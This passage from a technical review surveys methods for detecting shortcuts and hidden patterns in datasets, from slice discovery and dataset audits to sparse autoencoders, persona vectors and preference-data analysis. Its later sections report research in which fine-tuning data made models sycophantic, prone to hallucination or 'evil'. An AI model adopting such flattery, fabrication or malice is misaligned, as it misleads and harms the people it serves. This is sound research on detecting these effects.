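Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known failing groups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare, some broke a correlation and others had many wrong labels. Domino accurately identified 36% of the groups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. For 35% of the rare groups in the photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the group's name or a synonym, and for 57% the name was among its ten highest-ranked phrases.

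For groups that broke a correlation, Domino's clustering did worse than sorting images by true and predicted class. This may be because the images sorted by class need no further sorting. In the cow table, for example, all 25 photographs of cows that the model classifies as camels show cows standing on sand.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, improved on Domino by linking each image to those with the most similar embeddings. Their method, MCSD, selects a set of images with high losses and many links between them. The table shows what percentage of the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to the planted group.

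| Method | Groups that break a correlation | Rare groups | Groups with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions and clusters the misclassified images by those concepts. On four datasets, 83% to 100% of its top ten images belonged to the planted group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. However, the concepts included the attributes that defined the planted groups, such as the background, so CB-SLICE did not have to discover an unnamed attribute.

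CB-SLICE's explanations can still correct a description that is too broad. In Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, the known problem is landbirds pictured on water, but the model classified about 80% of these birds correctly. CB-SLICE found a group of landbirds that the model had wrongly described as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds, as were practically all of those with a lake in the background. A table of class against background would not have shown the role of size.

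CB-SLICE can also indicate why a model fails on a group. If the model predicts the group's main concepts correctly but still gets the class wrong, the usual cause is a combination of concepts that was rare in training. In CelebA, this exposed a failure on blond men without big noses.

These tests may be easier than real use. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave each model one to three failing groups by mislabelling those groups in the training data, then measured the share of them that each method found.

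| Method | Artificial images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The rates were much lower for real photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient definition of success there. All the methods did worse when a model had several failing groups, often because they merged two groups into one. On real photographs, they all also did worse on narrow groups, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras. It is unclear whether the rates would be the same for groups that fail because they are rare.

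Real datasets don't come with a list of failing groups to check a method's results against. *HiBug2* (2025), which labels the attributes of each image and then searches their combinations, notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate its methods.

### Whether the description is true

A clear description of a cluster can still be wrong about the model. Suppose a model recognises 90% of cows on beaches. Slice discovery looks for errors, so it might return only the 10% that the model misses, and a person would conclude that the model always fails on beaches.

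In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought an object detector failed. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with PlaneSpot's and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

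Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct than those that fitted fewer. Among the groups that three students saw, all three gave the same description for only a quarter. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) involves people earlier, by asking them whether particular texts belong to a failing group and using the answers to refine the group.

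Chance can also produce false descriptions, because the worst of many groups will look bad even if the errors are random. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) checks for this by randomly reassigning each property, such as "long question", among the examples. Any gaps in error rate after this shuffling are due to chance. A property counts as real only if its gap stands out from these and it also shows a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out examples.

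In a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables, the error rate was 65% when the answer required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% otherwise, and the method confirmed this pattern. It confirmed no patterns in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that none existed. In simulations with samples of these sizes, the method confirmed real gaps of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, and only gaps of 36 to 47 points were confirmed in about 80% of runs. The simulated property was present in half of the examples, so a rare combination would be even harder to confirm.

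Another option is to fix the comparison before seeing the results. *meval* (2025) compares each group with the one that differs in every attribute, such as women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This could hide the model's failure in the cows and camels example. If the animal counts as an attribute, cows on sand are compared with camels on grass, and the model fails equally badly on both.

### What imbalance does to explanations

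Averaging heatmaps over a class mostly shows how the model treats the majority. Suppose the background scores 0.8 in favour of "cow" for each of the 475 cows on grass and 0.8 against it for each of the 25 on sand. The average is 0.72 in favour, which correctly suggests that the model uses the background but does not reveal the cows for which the background leads to the wrong answer. A cue that appears only in those 25 photographs would average 0.04 over the class, even if it scored 0.8 in each of them, and could easily be mistaken for noise.

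Clustering the heatmaps avoids averaging, but a rare group may have too few examples to form a cluster. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on classes of 500 images, with as few as 10 from the rare group. It worked well when the misleading feature was a dark background. In photographs of smiling people, where the misleading feature was a watermark's opacity, only 6 of the 30 images SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. For hair colour, with sex as the misleading feature, the researchers could not obtain usable groups.

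Automatic clustering almost never worked. After trying many settings, the researchers usually had to plot the heatmaps as points in two dimensions and draw the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the misleading feature could have reproduced some of their results.

SpRAy sometimes found patterns other than the rare groups the researchers were looking for. In microscope images of tissue, it grouped images with a black bar across them, which by chance appeared in only one class. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped faces by background colour. These patterns may be real shortcuts, but they drew attention away from the rare groups.

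### Combinations that never occur

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of cows on grass, 500 of camels on sand and no others. A model that recognises the animals and one that recognises only the backgrounds would both classify every training image correctly. They would also make no errors on test data that lacks cows on sand and camels on grass, so slice discovery could not reveal the problem by clustering errors.

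Better analysis of the same labels cannot solve this, as an example from materials science shows. *Stable but Hidden* (2026) considers two chemical elements that researchers have measured separately but never together. Suppose a property of the material follows

y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + δAB

where A and B are 1 if the element is present and 0 if not. The product AB is 0 in every measurement, so every value of δ fits the data equally well. *Stable but Hidden* adds that a pretrained model does not automatically fill this gap, and that disagreement among several models does not reliably predict the error. The photographs are worse still, because "cow" and "grass" always occur together and the labels cannot separate even their individual effects.

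Heatmaps cannot supply the missing value of δ, but explanations of correct answers can still help. If the heatmaps for correctly classified cows highlight the grass, a person who knows that cows sometimes stand on sand has reason to worry. The COVID-19 data had the same kind of gap, and heatmaps helped reveal that the detector used side markers.

Once someone has named the attributes, counting the examples with each combination also helps, because it shows which combinations are missing. Filling these gaps is harder. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that fit the labelled data equally well but disagree on a second, unlabelled set. A person can then label a few examples from that set to choose between the classifiers. This works only if the second set contains the missing combinations.

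A developer could also generate the missing images, but the generator's training data would lack the same combinations. *CoInD* (2025) trained a generator on coloured digits with some combinations left out. About 52% of the images it generated for the missing combinations had the right digit and colour. The rate was above 90% for some combinations and nearly zero for others, so a developer would have to check the images before using them as a test.

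Generated medical images are harder to check. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) removed combinations of age, sex and race from a chest X-ray dataset, including Black women over 80, and generated X-rays for them. It could compare these with the real X-rays it had removed. A developer whose data never included such patients could not make this comparison.

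The most reliable remedy is to collect a few real examples. Ten photographs of cows on sand would be enough to reveal a model that relies only on the background. Even a model that gets only half of such photographs wrong has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all ten right.

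## Measuring shortcut risk in a dataset before a model is trained on it

A partial-input test trains a classifier on only part of each input to check whether that part predicts the label. For example, if the animals in the photographs of cows and camels were painted over, a classifier trained on the backgrounds should do no better than chance. If it still does well, the backgrounds predict the label. Researchers have used this test mostly on text. It needs only a small classifier that takes little compute, so a developer can run it on a dataset before training the intended model.

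### Classifiers that see half of each example

The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. Crowd workers read a photograph's caption and wrote three new sentences: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Telling the three apart should require the caption, so a classifier that sees only the new sentence should be right about a third of the time. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a simple text classifier given only these sentences was right about 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text.

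Out of habit, the workers often added a negative word such as "nobody" to make a sentence false, and often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", to make a sentence true. The same year, Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets of this kind in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and found that several contained wording that revealed the answers in the same way.

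A classifier that fails the test does not prove that the dataset is clean. Suppose half of the first sentences and half of the second sentences mention a colour, and the label is "implied" whenever both do or neither does. The label can't be predicted from either sentence alone, but a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) builds datasets with patterns like this and also finds real ones in SNLI. When a classifier that saw only the second sentence was also given some trivial patterns from the first, it could solve 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard.

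*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) cites work on skin lesions that removed the medically relevant parts of each photograph and checked whether a model could still classify it. If the model does well, something left in the photographs reveals the label, but somebody still has to work out what. *Data AUDIT* instead starts with a list of suspected shortcuts.

### Utility and detectability

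The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives two scores to every attribute that someone has recorded about the images, such as the clinic or the patient's age. Utility is the information that the attribute A gives about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures the label's uncertainty in bits. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

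The hospital tag's utility can be calculated from the table of 1,000 hand radiographs. Young children make up 20% of the images, so the label's entropy is 0.72 bits. Among the 220 images with a tag, 82% show young children, and the entropy is 0.68 bits. Among the 780 without one, 3% do, and the entropy is 0.17 bits. The weighted average is 0.22 × 0.68 + 0.78 × 0.17 = 0.28 bits. The tag's utility is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 bits, which means that knowing whether an image has a tag removes about 61% of the uncertainty about the label.

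A useful attribute is harmless if the model has no way of seeing it. If the hospital recorded the tags in a spreadsheet but cropped them out of every image, their utility would still be 0.44 bits. Detectability measures whether the attribute is visible in the input. Pavlak and colleagues split the images into three parts and train a network on two of them to predict the attribute in the third, then rotate the parts until every image has a prediction Â. They then calculate

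CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

Detectability is the information that the prediction gives about the attribute among images with the same label. Controlling for the label matters because the network, like a probe, could predict the cropped tags from the bones alone. Its answer would then always be "tag" for young children, which gives no information about which of them had one, so the detectability would be zero.

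A small positive score could still be due to chance, so Pavlak and colleagues swap attribute values between similar examples many times and recalculate the score each time. They count an attribute as detectable if its original score is higher than 95% of the scores calculated after swapping.

### Tests on planted artifacts

The researchers tested the method on 7,387 photographs of skin lesions from a public collection called HAM10000, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. They first invented an attribute by assigning each image a random "yes" or "no" that correlated with the diagnosis, without changing the images themselves. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted this attribute well above chance, but the score that controls for the diagnosis correctly showed no detectable attribute.

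Then they added random noise of different strengths to see how faint an artifact the method could pick up.

| Strength of noise | AUC of a network that looks for it | Detectability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| None | 0.52 | 0.000 |

The shuffle test still flagged the noise at a strength of 0.01, even though people could not see it. Most known artifacts in medical data were found by checking images by eye, which would have missed this noise.

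The two scores also predicted how much harm an artifact did. Pavlak and colleagues planted artifacts in 36 combinations of type and strength of correlation, trained a malignancy classifier on each, and tested it on images where the correlation was as unfavourable as possible. Artifacts with higher utility reduced accuracy more, and among artifacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage. The four combinations classed as undetectable all involved very mild image compression and had practically no effect on the classifiers.

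### Cameras, clinics and missing thermometers

Pavlak and colleagues then screened HAM10000's own attributes, leaving out age, sex and lesion position because these are medically relevant. They ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin tone, rulers in the image and gentian violet, an ink used to mark skin. They believed they were the first to document the risk from image source in this popular dataset, which researchers had been using for years.

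A model can still use a low-ranked attribute as a shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a skin-cancer model that had learned to associate clinicians' markings with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives when an image contained these markings.

A follow-up by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. npj Digital Medicine has since published the study, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

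The first dataset was ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. Both scores in the table run from about 0 to 1 after adjustment for chance, so they can't be compared with the 0.44 bits for the hospital tag.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
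| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the file rather than the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic. They had resized all images to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have detected the original size from other traces. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but gave no information about the diagnosis, although it had ranked second in HAM10000. A developer therefore can't apply one dataset's ranking to another, even for the same disease.

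ICT&health gives an example of how such a link can arise when images come from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and often put a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. The other was a general practice with a different camera and far fewer cancers. Neither the ruler nor the camera would help a model detect cancer in a photograph from a patient's phone.

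There is no standard threshold for a concerning utility, but even a value of 0.05 can be worth investigating. To relate utility to model performance, Drenkow and colleagues add an obvious mark, such as a watermark, to images and vary how closely it follows the label. They train a model at each setting and test it on images where the link is reversed, so that every benign lesion has the mark and no malignant one does. When the mark's utility was as low as that of image size, the model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an upper bound for real attributes, because they are harder to see than a watermark and the correlation would reverse completely at few clinics.

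The second dataset contained 5,201 short extracts from medical records, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, about compliance and about appearance, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. An audit of only race and sex would have missed this strongest candidate shortcut. Models that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

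The third dataset covered 34,386 patients in intensive care, and the task was to predict who would die. Missing values made up many of the most detectable attributes. A missing temperature, for example, appeared in the table as a negative number, which any model can detect. Whether staff took a measurement may depend on the hospital's habits as much as on the patient's condition.

For the intensive care data, the researchers had to change G-AUDIT's calculation so that it does not control for the label when the input influences the label. A skin disease affects how the lesion looks, so controlling for the diagnosis removes a misleading association. In intensive care, the measurements come before the outcome, and controlling for the outcome can make unrelated factors appear related. Suppose injuries and a certain disease are unrelated among patients in general, but both can be fatal. Among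 patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so the two appear related.

Like ICON, both methods can screen only recorded attributes, so they can't score a tag that nobody recorded. File properties are easy to add to any list because the computer automatically stores the dimensions and often the date. The original method also examines each attribute separately, so it could miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination, like the colours in the pairs of sentences.

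Running more tests on the same list does not solve this, and it produces false alarms. Cajas and colleagues, whose toolkit also depends on recorded attributes, compared 12 detectors on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would have missed a small planted effect, which only five detected.

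### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply a long list of properties that nobody had to write down. People usually train one on the activations of a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), one layer of the model produces a list of numbers x. The SAE converts x into a longer list a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

a = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

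W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, all of which the SAE learns. In the simplest version, f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in a is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs use a fixed limit instead, such as TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

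Sparsity allows a layer to hold more features than it has numbers. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which we can draw as a point on a page, and three features with directions 120 degrees apart: French, emojis and slang. If the encoder uses the same directions, a token with French at strength 3 gives 3 for French and −1.5 for each of the others. The function f turns the negative values into zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. If French and emojis are both present at strength 3, the encoder gives only 1.5 for each. This works as long as such features rarely occur together.

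The features start as unlabeled columns. To label one, researchers show a language model passages that activate it and others that do not, then ask what the activating passages have in common.

### Describing texts through a reader model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an SAE, a tool developed to study language models, to study data. Their reader model was Llama 3.3 70B, with a 65,536-feature SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. They passed each text through the reader and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached on any token. They then reduced each value to a yes or no, producing a table with a row for every text and a column for every feature. The reader does not have to be the model that wrote the texts or the one that a developer plans to train.

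The simplest use of the table is to compare two datasets by subtracting the share of texts that have each feature in one dataset from the share in the other, then looking at the largest differences. Jiang and colleagues first tried this on film descriptions of different genres and on answers written in different tones. They scored each of the top five features 1 if it matched the known difference, 0.5 if it described a related property and 0 if it was unrelated. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For answers in an "organised" tone, one of the top features had a label about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

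They then compared the answers of different models to the same prompts. LLaVA-Next is a model for text and images whose language part came from an older model, Vicuna. Its answers contained stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody" 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna's. The method found this difference without anyone specifying it in advance. A developer planning to train a new model on such answers would want to know about it.

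A language model can instead read pairs of answers, propose differences and summarise them. This cost two to eight times as much as the SAE, and the differences it proposed were smaller on average. The SAE's cost advantage grows with the number of datasets compared, because each text goes through the reader model only once. The comparison mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, so a current model might propose better differences.

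The table can also help if someone already has a suspicion. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts in which a model was stuck in a loop, an ordinary search by meaning returned a message about a software problem, while the SAE returned a text that kept repeating "de la peur et".

### Properties that occur together

A comparison needs two datasets, but the same table can expose odd patterns within one. Jiang and colleagues score how strongly two features i and j go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

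NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both features. NPMI is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they only appear together. Most of the highest-scoring pairs are uninteresting, such as "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore keep only high-scoring pairs whose labels differ in meaning, for instance those with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

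The score can pick up very rare patterns. Suppose 10 texts out of 1,000 are in Croatian, and all 10 contain emojis, as do 40 other texts. Then p(i, j) is 0.01, p(i) is 0.01 and p(j) is 0.05, which gives an NPMI of 0.65. But coincidences can also score highly. If two features each appear only once, in the same text, they get a score of 1.

Jiang and colleagues mixed 10 AI-written texts into 990 texts from the Pile, a large public collection for training language models. The planted texts paired traits, including Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative opinions on economics with an academic tone. The SAE method recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read all 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations found the pairs only some of the time. Its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, even with its randomness set to zero.

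This was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers knew which pairs to look for. The SAE had 61,521 labelled features, which makes about 1.9 billion possible pairs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to read the texts behind the top pairs and decide what the pattern is.

Some of the patterns found in real data were worth that effort. In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language appeared together with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, questions and answers appeared together with software because the dataset contains many pages from the programming forum Stack Exchange.

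The most convincing case came from Tulu 3, a model with public training data. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from its fine-tuning prompts and responses. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses, which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct." The language-model baseline did not find this correlation.

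The researchers then wrote new prompts to test whether the model had learned the habit. Tulu 3 used the phrase when a problem had several parts and a character in it, and sometimes for programming questions too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the AI model that had generated the data, and it is unclear whether the developers wanted Tulu 3 to pick it up. The phrase is harmless, but the same search could find a worse habit, including in preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response.

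### Simpler tools often find the same defect

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features help to train probes. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and picked the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average, whether in normal conditions, with few examples or with unbalanced classes. Logistic regression on the original activations did better on average than SAE probes when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

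One task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A single SAE feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the data and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could score well by checking the last character.

The feature helped the researchers find a real artifact, but they did not need an SAE to find it. When they ran their logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Counting the last characters in each class would have taken even less work, but someone would have had to think of doing it.

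In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature responded to ungrammatical text. It was often active on sentences labelled "grammatical", and many of these really were ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 examples, their vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, but on the examples where the vote and the original label differed, the SAE feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did.

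The labels on features can also be wrong, which is a more serious problem for describing data. One feature recognised places in Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its label described names of researchers and scientific authors. Another, for mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. A developer who relied on its label would conclude that a French dataset hardly mentioned living rooms.

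### Do the features mean anything?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether SAEs find the features they are supposed to find. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

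The researchers then trained SAEs on a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, and compared them with versions that could barely learn. One kept its feature directions fixed at random values. Another had random encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

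| Measure | Trained SAE | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well the labels predict activations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes on a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damaging than it looks, because "random" is too strong a word for the version that came closest. Its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that predicted their activations with more than 70% accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

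Much of this matters less for describing data than for explaining a model. Features have to match what a language model computes if they are to explain how it works, but a feature can help find odd texts just by responding to them, and a person can check the result by reading the texts. For example, "I hope it is correct" was in the Tulu 3 data whether or not the "hope" feature corresponded to anything important inside the model used to read the data.

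The results of Kantamneni and colleagues also don't rule out the search for correlated pairs. Logistic regression needs a label to predict, such as "human" or "AI", and nobody had labelled the Tulu 3 examples by whether they expressed hope. A fairer comparison would be with a count of repeated phrases, which might well have found the expression of hope because its wording is fixed. A phrase count would have more trouble finding slang or an academic tone.

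Chance is a bigger concern because, as Korznikov and colleagues note, some of tens of thousands of features will match any concept by accident. Comparing two random halves of one dataset on 61,521 features would produce about 60 differences significant at p < 0.001. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check whether the properties they reported were in the texts. This check catches wrong labels, but ruling out coincidence also requires held-out texts, as it does in slice discovery.

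Missing features are harder to deal with. If SAEs mostly learn common features, they may have none for a rare artifact, and the results would look the same as those for a clean dataset. Jiang and colleagues also warn of absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some examples because a more specific one responds instead. About 4,000 features of the SAE they used had no label, possibly because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones. Someone who used this SAE to screen training data for harmful texts could have missed them.

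## Predicting what a language model will learn from fine-tuning data

Tulu 3 learned the phrase "I hope it is correct" from its training data, but a model does not learn every pattern in its data. Searching a dataset produces a list of patterns a model might learn. To predict which ones it will learn, developers also have to consider how the training works and how the model already behaves.

### What fine-tuning rewards

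Developers usually fine-tune a language model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with one response, and training makes that response more probable. The model learns to imitate everything about the response, including its tone, length and mistakes.

Preference optimisation uses preference data, in which a person or another model has marked the chosen and rejected responses. Training should increase a reward r, which stands for how good a response is, without moving the model too far from its starting point π₀. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the ideal result:

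π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that needs no separate model of the reward. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability than the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

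This formula does not represent the reason for the choice. Suppose raters prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers happen to contain more links. Training can then lower the loss by making the model more accurate or by making it add links. If a link adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of a link by e², or about 7.4. A model that put links in 5% of its answers before training would then put them in 28%.

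### Persona vectors

If developers can name the habit that worries them, they can look for it in the model's activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) does this for character traits, mainly "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). The method has three steps:

1. Write a short description of the trait. An automated system uses it to generate prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite.
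2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations as it responds.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference, v, is the persona vector.

To check that each vector affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the model's activations as it generated text. The "evil" vector made the model describe unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

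The vector can also score training data, using a quantity called the projection difference:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) is the model's activations on the training response y, and a(x, y′) is its activations on y′, the model's own response to the same prompt. Suppose two training responses both score 5 for sycophancy. The model already flatters people who send prompts like the first one, so its own response scores 4.5 and the difference is only 0.5. Its own response to the second prompt scores 1, so the difference is 4, and training on that example should increase the model's sycophancy much more.

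Anthropic tested the projection difference on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers built datasets that gave a model unwanted traits, and report that the score predicted well which dataset would produce which trait. One dataset contained only maths problems with wrong answers that showed no signs of malice, yet the model trained on it showed all three traits.

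The researchers also fine-tuned models on samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. For each trait, they compared the samples with the highest projection difference, those with the lowest, and random ones. Models trained on the high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on the low-scoring samples usually showed less. This remained true after a language model had removed every sample that openly displayed the trait. Among the remaining samples, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay tended to score highly for sycophancy. Answers to vague questions promoted hallucination, perhaps because the model had to guess what the user meant.

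These comparisons used the two ends of the ranking, so they are weak evidence of how well the score orders the samples in between. In *Concept Influence*, a study from outside Anthropic, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They took four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained bad medical advice, offensive opinions, insecure code or mistakes in maths. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had a language model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

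The projection difference beat standard influence functions on the medical advice and the opinions, where the training texts resembled the test questions. On the maths mistakes, it was less reliable than gradient-based methods. A version that needs less compute because it leaves out the model's own response, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter, sometimes failed to identify the harmful maths examples at all. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's result, which was about comparing whole datasets rather than finding the bad examples within one. But they mean the method is less reliable where developers most need help, because the maths mistakes that lead to "evil" answers are harder to spot by reading than bad medical advice.

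### Features that raters reward

A persona vector is no use for a habit that nobody has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search preference data without a list of traits:

1. Convert both responses in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 32 features, about four of them active for any pair, and each represents a way in which two responses can differ.
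2. Show a language model five pairs with high values of a feature and ask it to describe the difference. Test the description on 300 other pairs, and discard it if it does not match the feature's values.
3. Estimate how each feature affects the choice:

   P(A is chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses. Without ℓ, any feature common in long answers could look popular just because raters like long answers.

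The first two steps do not use the raters' choices, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to compare responses, and find out what a model could learn from the comparisons. For instance, if the two responses in every pair either both refuse or both comply, the raters cannot express a preference about refusals.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively right answer. The table lists a few of the features they found, and the last column shows the change in how often a response wins when it has the feature, for responses of equal length.

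| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, on helpfulness and harmlessness | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment, on values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

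The result for sustainability shows how labels can favour a feature that is only correlated with what raters want. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters were probably penalising irrelevance. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of those raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid the subject even when someone asks about it.

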